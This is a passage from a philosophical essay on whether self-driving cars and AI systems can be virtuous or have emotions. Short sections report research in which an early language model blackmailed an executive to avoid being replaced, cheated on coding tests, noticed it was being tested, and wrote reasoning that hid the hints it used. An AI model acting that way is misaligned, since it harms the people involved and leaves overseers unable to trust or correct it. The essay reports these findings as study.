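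Groff and Symons argue that practical wisdom is different because it includes knowing when to break a rule and what to do instead. There is a short rule for this, which is to do what a practically wise person would do, but it is useless to anyone who isn't one. A machine's actions, by contrast, always derive from patterns in its training examples or from rules that somebody gave it. So it can reach the level of what Groff and Symons call a nice teenager, who means well but can't always tell what the situation needs.

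In one of their examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, then gets the chance to hear Primus, a band he has wanted to see all his life, in a city too far away for him to return the same night. They think some people would forgive him for going. The nice teenager insists that a promise is a promise. In a medical example, a hospital sometimes has to rank respect for individual patients against fairness to everyone who needs treatment. Engineers could train a system on examples of each principle, but how would it choose which one to apply? If it learned that from more training examples, the same question would arise about those.

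Gibea and Uszkai similarly distinguish good drivers from wise ones. Good drivers keep to the formal rules even when the rules don't fit the situation. A wise driver from Bucharest, where quick reactions help in traffic, might arrive in Thessaloniki and find the streets full of mopeds. She would see, without being told, that the same quickness is dangerous there.

There are two good replies to this argument. One is that its conclusion doesn't follow. Groff and Symons claim that no rule about promises or driving captures practical wisdom, and infer that no program could have it. But a brain works by chemistry, and chemistry contains no rule about when to break a promise. A learned driving policy likewise runs on arithmetic, but nobody can write down the driving rule it follows. That doesn't make the policy wise, but it shows that a regular mechanism can produce behavior that no rule about promises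 or driving captures.

The other reply to the regress is that people also rank respect against fairness, and they do so without consulting an endless series of higher principles. Groff and Symons explain this by treating practical wisdom as a power, a real capacity that does not reduce to regular sequences of events, and they accept that their argument commits them to a metaphysics of such powers. Someone who thinks everything in nature consists of regular sequences must either deny that people have practical wisdom or admit that a machine could in principle have it. So this argument depends on freedom from programming in an unusually deep sense.

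For evidence about actual machines, they discuss Sparrow, an older DeepMind chatbot that could not choose between its rules when they conflicted. Current models readily rank conflicting principles and give arguments for the ranking. People still dispute whether the ranking is arbitrary, which is harder to test than whether a model can produce one.

### Ends that came from somewhere else

Groff and Symons deny that a machine can act wisely, and Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, deny that it can act voluntarily at all. For Aristotle, an act is voluntary when it originates in the agent and the agent knows the particulars of what they are doing. Sison and Redín think machines meet neither condition. They argue that a machine has no will, meaning no desire or appetite that could start an action. Its power and goal come from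 outside, and it can select only the means. It also doesn't understand its purpose, because it merely follows mechanical rules. They therefore consider its operations closer to involuntary acts, which result from force or ignorance.

They apply this to a cash machine that reliably dispenses the right amount. They think calling it honest is like a child calling a cuddly toy good. We can ask whether a millionaire politician gives to the poor out of goodness or for publicity, but they think it makes no sense to ask this about a device that cannot depart from its algorithm.

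Another argument relies on Aristotle's distinction between action and production. The purpose of a generous act is partly to become a generous person, whereas the purpose of making a chair is the chair. On this view, machines belong to production, so people should judge them by their results, as they judge technique. The argument seems less decisive for driving, because a human driver also produces something, a safe arrival, and can be considerate while producing it. Anyone who classifies the car's driving entirely as production has already assumed that the car is only an instrument.

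The best reply to the point about external goals is that human character also has causes the person didn't choose, including genes, parents, a first language and habits formed long before a child can judge what it is becoming. If a goal that comes from outside can never become one's own, the considerate driver's concern for children isn't hers either, because she got it from her mother. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, makes a similar point about moral status. Natural selection shaped humans to survive and reproduce, and many believers think God made them to worship him, but neither origin seems to deprive them of moral status. He suggests that robots built with machine learning may resemble humans, whom evolution and culture have loosely programmed.

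Sison and Redín can answer that a person is able to reflect on what her mother taught her and reject it, while a machine is stuck with its goal. But this changes the question from where an agent's ends come from to what the agent can do with them, and some machines could do more with their ends than others. *Against Moral Deference* argues that sufficiently advanced artificial agents could deliberate about practical ends as well as means, and so have the control that responsibility requires, though they would still lack the moral perception to notice what matters. Gibea and Uszkai deny that artificial agents have even this control, because an algorithm sets the boundaries of their choices. An upbringing also sets boundaries on a person's choices, so Gibea and Uszkai need to explain why only an algorithm's boundaries rule out control.

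The reply does not refute the part of the argument about life. Sison and Redín hold that consciousness, intention and free will belong together in a living human being. They argue that a being has to feel in order to value anything, and has to value things in order to act for moral reasons. A living thing can thrive or go hungry, but nothing goes well or badly for the car, whatever quantity its planning software minimises.

 

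A car has nothing at stake, and this is a more serious obstacle to its acting for its own reasons than having been built in a factory. It is less clear that only a biological being could have something at stake. Sison and Redín appeal to the soul, which they admit cannot be verified empirically. Danaher imagines someone who learns that their loving spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology, and thinks it would be cruel to withdraw the spouse's moral status. It would also be odd to stop calling the spouse kind. But the alien is alive, so the example counts against requiring carbon-based biology and leaves open whether life is required.

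### What behaviour can establish

Danaher's own theory, ethical behaviourism, challenges any argument that depends on what goes on inside a machine. He argues that if a robot is "roughly performatively equivalent" to a being with significant moral status, meaning that it consistently behaves like one, people should give it the same status, which puts ethical limits on how they may treat it. His claim is about evidence for inner states, and he doesn't deny that they exist or that moral status may ultimately depend on them. Nobody observes another's pain directly, so behaviour has to be sufficient ground for believing in it. If a friend limps into your office and you see him jumping up and down the next day, you may suspect he was faking, but only because you have seen more of his behaviour.

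The point about evidence applies fairly well to virtue, since people judge whether a driver is considerate by what she does and says. The conclusion about moral status does not apply, because moral status concerns what others owe a being rather than how good that being is. A baby, a dog and a swindler all have moral status, but that does not make them virtuous. Likewise, a robot that gained moral status by recoiling from blows would be no closer to being considerate.

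Equivalence is also harder to reach for virtue than for moral status. Danaher thinks the threshold for moral status may be quite low, but a human virtue such as honesty shows in many parts of a person's life, and a car only drives. If a car drove like a virtuous person, that would support the claim that it has a functional virtue on the road, but little more.

A considerate driver and one looking for a house number slow down in the same way. Gibea and Uszkai object to behaviourism because what an agent does may reveal nothing about its reasons. Danaher partly answers this objection by counting every observable pattern as behaviour, including the workings of the brain. Presumably, then, an engineer may also examine the car's software, and two cars with different planners would not be equivalent merely because they brake alike.

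Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, thinks that the evidence should be wider still. In his view, to infer an inner state from behaviour is to look for the best explanation of that behaviour. If a real dog screams and shrinks away from a blow, the best explanation is that it feels pain, but if a robot dog does the same, a better explanation is that its designers built it to simulate pain. They didn't need to make it feel anything, and nobody knows how they would have done so. The robot also lacks the nerves and evolutionary history that support the inference for a real dog.

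Knowing how a car was designed counts against the claim that it feels concern, but leaves room for it to have reasons in a functional sense. If engineers trained the car to match careful drivers, that training explains why it slows better than the idea that it cares about the child. But the car can slow because it weighs the chance of a child being there against the delay, even if engineers designed it to weigh them. A pocket calculator likewise really does add, and it adds because somebody designed it to.

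### Artificial practical wisdom

In *Artificial Phronēsis*, the philosopher John Sullins (2020) describes artificial phronesis as a functional equivalent of practical wisdom. A machine that had it would deal ethically with people and other machines, even in new situations that need creative solutions. Sullins takes no position on whether machines will ever achieve it, but thinks they must if they are to be moral agents on a par with humans.

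Sullins agrees with Groff and Symons that practical wisdom is not a matter of always doing y in situation x. In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, he adds that every situation of real consequence is unique, so past cases are never quite enough to work out what to do. He treats this as a problem for designers and turns to John Dewey for help. Dewey tried to ground practical wisdom in nature, which might allow other kinds of agents to have it.

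Groff and Symons doubt that this can succeed, because no string of code works the way practical wisdom does. Sullins can reply that he wants an equivalent, not a copy of everything in the classical account. Other philosophers accept that machines might imitate practical wisdom but deny that this would make them moral agents. Gerdes, in *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics*, expects that engineers may eventually build a robot with "as if" practical wisdom, but it still wouldn't be an ethical agent in her view. Selmer Bringsjord says that machines can't have real practical wisdom, but that a "zombie" version is possible and he has one in his lab. Vallor, in *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, considers artificial practical wisdom useful mainly as a guiding ideal, since artificial agents have none of the faculties that practical wisdom brings together.

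Sullins warns of a machine that only seems ethical. It might behave like a real functional equivalent in most tests, so it would help to know how each reaches its decisions. One approach is to have the machine talk itself through a problem. Sullins (2023), in *Competent Ethical Reasoning in Robots*, presents this inner dialogue as a step towards artificial phronesis. But in *Ethical Implications of Robot Inner Speech*, Sullins explains that the dialogue is an additional process, meant more to benefit the user than to help the machine reason. A car built this way could slow because of a rule about parked vehicles and then tell its passenger that it had been thinking of the children.

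Language models can have the same gap. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the method is still good. Researchers change a consideration, check whether the answer changes, and compare the result with what the model wrote.

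### Two cars at the van

Suppose that two cars approach the parked van, brake at the same point and pass it at the same speed. One follows the fixed rule about slowing where a parked vehicle blocks the view. The other weighs the chance of a hidden child against the delay, can report what it weighed, and can revise its estimates when given new information. Suppose also that its reports are accurate, and that when engineers removed the possible child from its calculation and changed nothing else, it no longer slowed.

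The difference doesn't matter for a child behind this van, but it does when the circumstances change. In the earlier toy figures, slowing adds three seconds and reduces the harm of a collision by 9,000, so the weighing car slows whenever the chance of a child is above one in 3,000. News of a school sports day can raise the chance above that threshold and a deserted street can lower it below, but the car with the rule takes no account of either.

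However, a car that is open to reasons can also be swayed by bad ones. Suppose the chance that a child appears is one in a thousand and the passenger says she is terribly late. If the weighing car responds by giving each second four times the weight, the penalty is 12 + 10 = 22 for keeping its speed and 24 + 1 = 25 for slowing, so it no longer slows. A passenger's plea can't change the other car's rule. A wise driver would let the sports day change her estimate of the risk without letting a passenger's impatience change how much a child's safety counts. Adjustable weights don't provide that judgement, and Groff and Symons are right to ask what would.

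For Sison and Redín, the two cars are morally alike, because both are instruments whose goals come from outside. Constantinescu and Crisp would call neither car virtuous, though their example of the stone suggests that the weighing car acts more like a person. If virtue requires consciousness or a life in which things matter, being able to state and revise considerations is not enough to make a car virtuous.

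The difference between a car that follows a fixed rule and one that weighs reasons still matters morally to the people who share the street with them. If the rule is wrong, people can only complain to whoever wrote it. They can give the weighing car a reason, and check whether it responds to good reasons and resists bad ones. The cars can also fail differently. If the rule-following car hits a child who runs out from behind a hedge, it had no rule for hedges. If the weighing car does, it may have registered that a child could be there and kept its speed to save three seconds. A human driver who did that would be callous, but the car may only have been given a badly chosen number, unless something that cannot feel can still be callous.

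## Whether virtue requires felt emotion

A driver who keeps her speed when a child might be behind a van is callous partly because she doesn't feel the worry she should. A car that keeps its speed may also lack that worry, but this lack counts against the car only if good conduct requires feeling.

Aristotle thinks virtue requires felt emotion. His mean applies to feelings as well as actions, so people can have too much or too little fear, anger or pity. A virtuous person has these feelings "at the right time, about the right things, towards the right people", in the translation that Constantinescu and Crisp quote. Aristotle says that a man who feared nothing, not even earthquakes or the waves, would be some sort of madman, and that people who never get angry when they should seem foolish. A driver who is terrified each time he passes a parked van feels too much fear. One who passes a school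 at going-home time without any concern feels too little, even if habit keeps him at a safe speed.

### Self-control and weakness of will

Suppose four people, all late for work, drive up to the van. Ana slows down and doesn't mind, because she has no wish to hurry when a child might be there. Ben slows down too, but he badly wants to keep going and resents the delay. Carla thinks she ought to slow down, but she gives in to her hurry and drives on, feeling guilty. Dev drives on because he sees nothing wrong with it.

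Aristotle would call Ana virtuous and Dev vicious. Ben shows self-control by doing what he thinks right despite a contrary desire. Carla shows weakness of will, because a desire leads her to act against her judgement. Since Ana and Ben drive identically, a bystander can't tell virtue from self-control by watching them pass one van. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sees the same difficulty with AI systems, whose good behaviour in a test may come from a settled disposition or from a cue that somebody is evaluating them.

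The car does not easily fit any of the four descriptions. It has no self-control, because it has no contrary desire to control. It cannot be weak-willed either, because if the planner sets a speed of 10 mph and the car continues at 20, something has broken. Aristotle compares the weak-willed person to someone with a paralysed limb, which goes left when he means to move it right, but he adds that the soul must contain something that resists reason. The car can malfunction as the limb does, but it has nothing that resists reason.

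Aristotle would not call the car virtuous just because it, like Ana, acts well without a struggle. He says that we call animals temperate or self-indulgent only by metaphor, and that it would be tasteless to praise the gods for temperance, because they have no bad appetites. Temperance belongs to beings whose desires can go wrong and whose upbringing has corrected those desires. A car without desires is in the same position as the animals and the gods, so it deserves no credit for lacking inner conflict.

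The planner with the cost function is a harder case, because the three extra seconds count against slowing. The philosopher John McDowell holds that a virtuous person does not weigh such things against what the situation requires. Once Ana sees that a child may be there, her hurry gives her no reason to keep going, whereas Ben's hurry still gives him a reason, but an outweighed one. By that test the planner resembles Ben. An engineer could make it resemble Ana by deleting the time term whenever the risk passes some threshold, but it is hard to believe that this edit would turn self-control into virtue. Ben's hurry also makes him brake late and speed up too soon afterwards, and one day he may give in to it, whereas the three seconds have no further effect on the planner once it has finished the calculation.

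Constantinescu and Crisp argue that virtue requires the right feelings, that AI has no feelings of any kind, and that AI is therefore not virtuous. In their conclusion, they note that AI systems are never moody, dissatisfied or vengeful. They count this as a drawback, though it looks like an advantage over people, because a being with no feelings cannot act from a virtuous character either. The premise about virtue is Aristotle's. They give almost no argument for the premise about AI, and they word it oddly, saying that AI cannot "display" the right feelings. Robots can display feelings, and they themselves mention some that smile and whimper. They presumably mean that machines do not have feelings, and to assess that we need to know what having a feeling involves.

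### The parts of an emotion

Aristotle noticed that an emotion has more than one part. In *On the Soul*, he says one kind of expert would define anger as a desire for retaliation and another as a boiling of the blood around the heart. In the *Rhetoric*, as Zare points out, he distinguishes emotions partly by what they are about. A modern list might have five parts: an appraisal of the situation, a readiness to act, changes in the body, outward expression, and the feeling itself. A felt emotion is one that its bearer consciously experiences. A mimicked emotion reproduces the signs or effects of an emotion but is not known to involve feeling.

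At the van, the parts come out like this:

| Part | A worried driver | The car | In the car, this part is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | sees that the van could hide a child | estimates the chance of a child and the harm of a collision | partly reproduced |
| Readiness to act | lifts her foot and covers the brake | slows, so that it can stop sooner | partly reproduced |
| Bodily change | her heart beats faster | at most, builds up pressure in the brake lines | missing, or very faint |
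| Expression | frowns, warns her passenger | shows brake lights, perhaps a message on a screen | only displayed |
| Feeling | is worried | nobody has found any | unknown |

A car reproduces the appraisal only partly, because a person's appraisal concerns what an event means for that person. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) lists things that people appraise, such as whether a situation is new, whether they can control it, who caused it and whether it bears on their own concerns. A car can estimate control quite well from its stopping distance, but the nearest thing it has to a concern is the harm figure an engineer entered.

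Readiness to act also involves more than slowing down. When people become afraid, their attention narrows and they decide faster, and Goldenberg and Gross treat these changes as parts of fear, not consequences of it. A worried driver looks for feet under the van, but the car in the example still watches every direction and runs the same chain of modules at the same rate, with only a number in its calculation changed.

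Brake lights show the driver behind that the car is braking, whatever the reason. Adding a recorded voice that says "I'm being extra careful here" would make the car express concern, but would not make it any more concerned. We do not know whether the car feels anything, but that does not make the chances even, and nothing about a cost function with two terms gives us reason to suspect that the car does.

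### Fear as a number

Some engineers have proposed giving cars emotions. In *Designing Autonomous Vehicles*, Riaz and Niazi (2017) simulated a society of vehicles that follow social norms out of "fear". They took fear from the OCC model, developed by Ortony, Clore and Collins, which distinguishes 22 emotions and classes fear as "prospect-based", meaning that it concerns something bad that may happen. They calculated the strength of the fear using fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the truck is close" can be partly true.

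The vehicles have social ranks, from "very dominating" trucks and buses down to bicycles. In the main example, a heavy truck is about to slow down without regard for a smaller vehicle behind it when another high-ranking vehicle appears. The truck "fears" being seen and punished, so it keeps a safe distance. Riaz and Niazi compared their vehicles with others that moved by random walk and concluded that their design was better at avoiding collisions.

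Random movement is a weak baseline. Only a comparison with vehicles that keep their distance because of a plain rule could show what the fear contributes. The truck is also a poor model of consideration. It behaves well because it is being watched, and Aristotle ranks people who stand firm from fear of punishment below those who are brave. The list of ranked vehicles also leaves out pedestrians, so this society does not include the child behind the van.

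An engineer could take the risk figure in the toy planner, the chance of a child multiplied by the harm, and rename it "fear" without changing how the car drives. The name would be more appropriate if the variable did something beyond that calculation.

Suppose a child runs out in front of the car and escapes unhurt. The car then doubles all its harm figures, and the extra weight halves every minute. At the next van, the chance of a hidden child is one in 4,000. Without the near miss, the totals would be 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 for keeping speed and 6 + 0.25 = 6.25 for slowing, so the car would keep its speed. Just after the near miss, the totals are 8 and 6.5, so it slows. If it reaches the van two minutes later, the totals are about 6.1 and 6.3, so it keeps its speed.

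An event triggers a state in this car that fades with time and changes how the car treats other hazards. The state can be excessive or deficient. The extra wariness is sensible if the next van is on the same street, where the child's friends may be playing, but excessive if the van is on the hard shoulder of a motorway. So something like Aristotle's mean can apply to a software variable, whether or not the car feels anything.

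### Whether the feeling itself matters

In 1884 the psychologist William James argued that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's body, so people are afraid because they tremble. Without the bodily sensations, he thought, all that remains is "a cold and neutral state of intellectual perception", which is a fair description of the car's risk estimate. If James is right and virtue requires emotions, the car cannot be virtuous however well it drives. Aristotle would agree at least in part, since the *Rhetoric* defines fear as a kind of pain or disturbance at the thought of a coming evil, which rules out a fear that doesn't hurt at all.

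Functionalists, by contrast, identify an emotion by what causes it and what it does. Goldenberg and Gross ask whether a system interprets situations in context and reorganises its processing in response. They would not disqualify it for lacking a face, a racing heart or even conscious feeling. They compare it to a group under threat, whose attention narrows and whose decisions speed up for as long as the threat lasts, although no single body contains the fear. The car that stays wary for a minute or two has a small part of this kind of response.

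The functional view can also explain why feeling seemed so important for virtue. Worry makes a driver notice the van, act quickly and keep taking care when nobody is checking. If something else did all that in a car, the people on the street would lose nothing. A defender of felt emotion can reply that we admire Ana partly for caring about the child, and not just for the safe driving that her caring produces. I think this reply is hard to resist when we are praising a person's character.

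The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh avoids the dispute by asking what morality relies on in practice. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) held that what matters morally about artificial agents is how they perform and how people perceive them, whatever their mental states. He later applied this view to emotion. If morality depends on emotions, robots seem unable to be moral, because they lack consciousness and feelings, and it is unclear how anyone could establish that they had them. Robots that merely followed rules would be "psychopathic" and dangerous. But engineers might build robots that learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. Coeckelbergh finds this less troubling than it sounds, because people cannot inspect each other's feelings either and so rely on appearances such as faces, voices and conduct.

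Coeckelbergh's view differs from Danaher's behaviourism, which treats behaviour as evidence of what is inside. For Coeckelbergh, the appearance itself is what matters morally. But appearances matter among people because they usually accompany feelings and are hard to fake for years. A manufacturer can add a worried voice to a car in an afternoon, and the car can keep up that appearance indefinitely.

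### Psychopaths, Kantians and Stoics

A psychopath, in the usual description, knows the rules and can talk convincingly about remorse, but feels little guilt or fear and is not much moved by other people's distress. He is a problem for the view that appearance is enough for virtue, since his charm makes him more dangerous. Coeckelbergh can answer that the charm eventually fails, and that his victims had no better evidence to judge him by. That may be true, but their reasons for trusting him don't make him good.

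The functional view explains the psychopath better. Other people's distress does not have the effects on a psychopath that it has on most people, and we can describe this difference without mentioning how anything feels. The case also gives less support to the view that virtue requires feeling than it first seems to, because psychopaths are conscious and feel anger and pleasure but lack a particular kind of concern.

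Constantinescu and Crisp write that a lack of moral motivation turns artificial agents into "artificial psychopaths". A psychopath is dangerous because he pursues what he wants regardless of other people's pain, so the comparison is misleading for a car, which has no desires. But the car also lacks sympathy, so it won't protect anything its rules leave out, such as a hedge.

Other theories of virtue require less emotion than Aristotle's does. Kant describes a man whose own sorrows have extinguished his sympathy for others, but who still helps them out of duty. Kant thinks this help has a moral worth that it would lack if it came only from a warm temperament. For him, virtue is strength in doing one's duty against inclination, so he would judge Ben much more favorably than Aristotle would. Kant's view helps the car's case less, because the dutiful man acts from respect for the moral law, which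 Kant considers a feeling that reason produces, and has to adopt his principles freely.

The Stoics went further and treated fear and anger as mistaken judgements that a wise person would not make. They allowed the wise person some "good feelings", including caution, a reasonable avoidance that replaces fear. The federal investigators looked for caution in the Santa Monica crash, and it seems that a car could have a calm avoidance of bad outcomes. But the Stoics also thought that such a state requires assent, which means considering how things appear and accepting the appearance as true. They thought animals could not do this. So a Stoic would want to know whether the car judges that there may be a child or merely reacts.

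In *The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion*, Miao (2026) describes the Buddhist concept of *mettā*, or loving-kindness, as a deliberate attitude of goodwill towards everyone, including strangers and enemies, rather than a passing feeling. Miao concludes that engineers could give it to a robot as a core directive without simulating any emotion. Impartial goodwill would suit a car well, since the child behind the van is a stranger, not a customer. But Miao also calls *mettā* a conscious choice, and describes *karuṇā*, or compassion, as deep empathy with suffering. A directive can reproduce the impartiality, but it is not evidence that the car chooses or empathizes.

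These theories make it harder to deny that a car can be virtuous merely because it feels no pity. But they require respect, assent or conscious intention instead, and the case for a car having any of those is no stronger than the case for it feeling pity.

### Emotion concepts inside language models

There is more reason to look for emotion in a large language model than in a formula that an engineer wrote. The model learns from vast amounts of human writing, and it can better predict what an angry customer will write next if it represents the anger. Researchers look for such representations in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

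One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that identifies the emotion of a text from a language model's activations. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether it affects what the model writes. Researchers test that by steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations while the model runs. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) used both methods and found that emotion representations pointed in consistent directions across a network's layers, datasets and languages. Even in Hindi, where the method worked worst, steering produced an average shift of roughly 50%.

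Anthropic's interpretability researchers did a much more detailed study of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, proceeded as follows:

1. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who feels that emotion. The stories could not use the word itself.
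2. They recorded the model's activations on each story and averaged them for each emotion.
3. From each average they subtracted the average across emotions, which left a vector for what was distinctive about, say, the desperate stories.
4. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg and left the rest of the message unchanged, the "terrified" vector became more active. This response is close to an appraisal. The main direction along which the vectors differ also correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

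Steering experiments showed that the vectors influence the model's behaviour. In one scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The researchers used an early version because the final one recognised too often that it was being tested. In another experiment, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector and in about 70% when they strengthened it.

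In some of the runs where the model cheated, an internal state changed its conduct, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. A whimpering robot is the opposite case, because it expresses an emotion with no such state behind it. Anyone who judges a machine's emotions by appearances would be wrong about both.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the "functional emotions" they found do not imply any subjective experience. The function also has gaps, since they looked for a representation that tracks a character's mood throughout a conversation and did not find a convincing one. The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the same vectors represent emotions in the user, the assistant and characters in stories. The model may still recover an earlier mood from the earlier text, so this doesn't prove that it has no lasting emotional states.

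Goldenberg and Gross think the results fall short of functional emotion. In people, the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity on different occasions, so a single consistent vector for fear looks to them more like a learned concept of fear. They add that the vectors do not reorganise the fixed structure of the model's processing. This second objection seems too quick, because a brain's wiring hardly changes during a fright either; only the activity in it does. But they are right that nobody has shown that the model's attention narrows, or that its priorities change for the length of an episode, as they do in a frightened person.

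In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) asks a narrower question, whether language models have states that function as pleasure and displeasure. He finds good evidence for some minimal conditions, namely that the states are internal, can be positive or negative and stronger or weaker, and arise in suitable situations without anyone asking the model how it feels. The evidence is weak for a further condition, that pleasure makes a creature seek more of something and displeasure makes it seek less. In the blackmail scenario, both the "happy" and the "sad" vectors lowered the rate of blackmail, which is not what one would expect if unpleasantness were driving the behaviour. Williams points out that the states could instead be preferences, judgements about value, or beliefs about how a character feels, much as an actor can keep track of his character's pain without being in pain himself.

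Even if further experiments found every missing function of emotion in the model, they would not settle whether it feels anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the possibility that the vectors are evidence only of what models have imitated. Imitation would explain why the vectors exist, though perhaps not all their effects. The paper adds that concluding from the vectors that the model is conscious depends on computational functionalism, the view that running the right computations is enough to make something conscious. Someone who agrees with James about the body will not draw that conclusion.

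For Zare, language models most obviously lack a stake in what happens. A model can keep running after it is told its power is low, but a robot with a flat battery stops. Zare thinks a machine could have emotions if variables such as battery charge affected its ability to keep running and changed what it attended to and did. These emotions would amount to character only if the machine also had a continuous history and a lasting model of itself. An electric car has one advantage over a chatbot here, because its battery can actually run down. But a collision with a child would barely damage the car. A stake in its own survival might give it something like fear for itself, but not the concern for somebody else that consideration requires.

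Engineers could look for emotion vectors in a car with a learned driving policy. They would average the network's activations over recordings of people driving past vans near schools, then subtract the average over other driving at the same speeds, because otherwise the vector might represent only slow driving. Then they would add the vector as the car approached a hedge on a quiet road. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) gives a reason to run the test on the driving network itself: even when a single vector transfers between models, related concepts may not keep the same arrangement and effects. If the car slowed for the hedge and kept driving cautiously for the next few streets, its network would contain something that affects driving in some of the ways worry does, learned from people who were worried. The car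 would pass this test whether or not it felt anything.

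## Virtue models for driving software

Calling a risk figure "fear" or a weight "prudence" does not change how a car drives. Several groups have proposed building virtue into driving software, although whether a machine can feel remains unsettled. Depending on the proposal, the virtue is a choice of weights, an input to a moral verdict, the result of training, a list of minimum scores, or a skill copied from wise local drivers. For each proposal, it helps to ask what the car would do differently if the engineers kept the design but dropped the word "virtue".

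### Weights that suit the vehicle's role

Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes, engineers at Stanford, turned duties into constraints on what the car may do and consequences into costs that it trades against each other. (This is J. Christian Gerdes, not the Gerdes who wrote about "as if" practical wisdom.) Somebody still has to decide how much each cost counts. For this the group used virtue ethics and looked to the vehicle's role in society, since people expect different things of a good taxi driver and a good ambulance driver.

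Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, used virtue ethics to help set the balance between following the planned path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. She tested the design choices on a real car, on a two-lane road with a double yellow line and an obstacle in the lane. If engineers make the line a strict constraint, the car has to wait until the obstacle is gone. If they soften the constraint, so that crossing the line is penalised but possible, the car can pull round the obstacle when nothing is coming, as many law-abiding people would.

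In the toy planner from earlier, a vehicle's role can change its decision. Suppose the chance of a hidden child is one in 2,000, and the planner picks the option with the lower total. For a taxi, the total is 3 + 5 = 8 for keeping speed and 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 for slowing, so it slows. An ambulance with a patient on board might count each second double. Its totals are then 6 + 5 = 11 and 12 + 0.5 = 12.5, so it keeps its speed. A bleeding patient should perhaps be able to change the weights like this, but a passenger who is merely late shouldn't, and the idea of a role explains the difference.

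That gives the engineer a reason for choosing one number over another, which a bare cost function does not. But once the weights are in the software, the car drives the same way whether they came from reflection on good ambulance drivers or from a guess. How the engineer ties the weights to the role also matters. If the weights depend on the type of vehicle, the ambulance will hurry past the van even when it is returning to the depot without a patient. A good crew would slow down then, because they know the hurry was for the patient's sake.

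Thornton's other system, which controls a car's speed as it approaches a pedestrian crossing, comes closer to the case of the van. The car cannot directly observe whether somebody is going to cross, so it maintains an estimate, which engineers call a belief. A policy worked out in advance sets the acceleration for each belief. Thornton designed the system in two rounds, using a method that traces engineering specifications back to human values, and tested the results on a closed course. A car like this can respond to the possibility that somebody will cross and revise its estimate, but this ability doesn't depend on the idea of virtue.

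According to Gibea and Uszkai, Gerdes later argued, in 2020, that developers have room to build care, civility, courage and flexibility into automated vehicles, though he admitted that virtue theory gives less explicit guidance in traffic than rival theories do. Civility might mean leaving a gap for someone who wants to merge, but courage is harder to translate into driving because the car has nothing to fear. The industry has mostly taken a different approach. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes said that manufacturers have generally rejected utilitarian programming and developed approaches such as responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules about keeping distance. These rules would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them, but some people, such as children who run into the road, do not.

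### Character as an input to moral judgement

The Agent-Deed-Consequence model, or ADC, began as an account of how people make moral judgements. It holds that they react separately to a person's character or intentions, the person's action, and its outcome, then combine the three reactions. People may still approve overall of a driver who breaks a rule (a bad deed) while rushing an injured passenger to hospital (a good intention) and gets there safely (a good consequence). The three components correspond roughly to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism.

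In *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević (2020) proposed putting the model into cars. His main example is a terrorist attack like the one in Nice in 2016, when a man drove a truck into a crowd. Suppose five terrorists drive such a truck at pedestrians and self-driving cars. A car that only minimises deaths would hit one pedestrian rather than a truck with five people in it, and the terrorists could exploit this. Cars with the ADC model would first try to avoid all casualties, but after a few seconds they would detect the truck's repeated attacks and tag it as a bad agent. From then on, they would stop counting the terrorists' lives against those of pedestrians, and empty cars might block the road.

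Dubljević does not think engineers need to program intentions to achieve this. Cars could have "limited functional simulacra" of morality. Obedience to traffic law would stand in for good deeds, and a count of the people at risk would stand in for consequences. For the agent component, he suggests technology that armed forces use to tell friends from enemies.

This design assesses the truck's virtue or vice and gives the car no character of its own. Judging the truck can change the decision in ways that a plain count of lives would not, although an engineer could get the same effect with a rule about vehicles that attack people. The judgment could also be badly wrong. A bus whose brakes have failed on a long hill may hit one car after another. A system that infers malice from repeated collisions would label the bus malicious too and stop counting its passengers, which is worse than anything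 the simple count would do.

More recent work on the model has the same outward focus. According to NC State (2025), Dubljević and colleagues have expressed it in deontic logic, a formal language for stating what ought to be done as well as what is the case. In their example, a system that manages traffic lights should give priority to an ambulance with flashing lights, but not to another vehicle whose driver has stuck flashing lights on it. Telling the two apart is useful, but being honest itself would not make the system any better at it.

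The agent component could instead describe the car itself. Suppose one car slows at the parked van, another keeps its speed, and there turns out to be no child. Both cars have obeyed the limit and hurt nobody, so if consequences are judged by actual harm, only the agent component can separate them. But Cecchini and Dubljević, in *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, match the three components to driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk. The risk component already counts against the car that kept its speed, because it imposed a risk on anyone who might have been behind the van. Driving style then covers matters such as how smoothly the car brakes.

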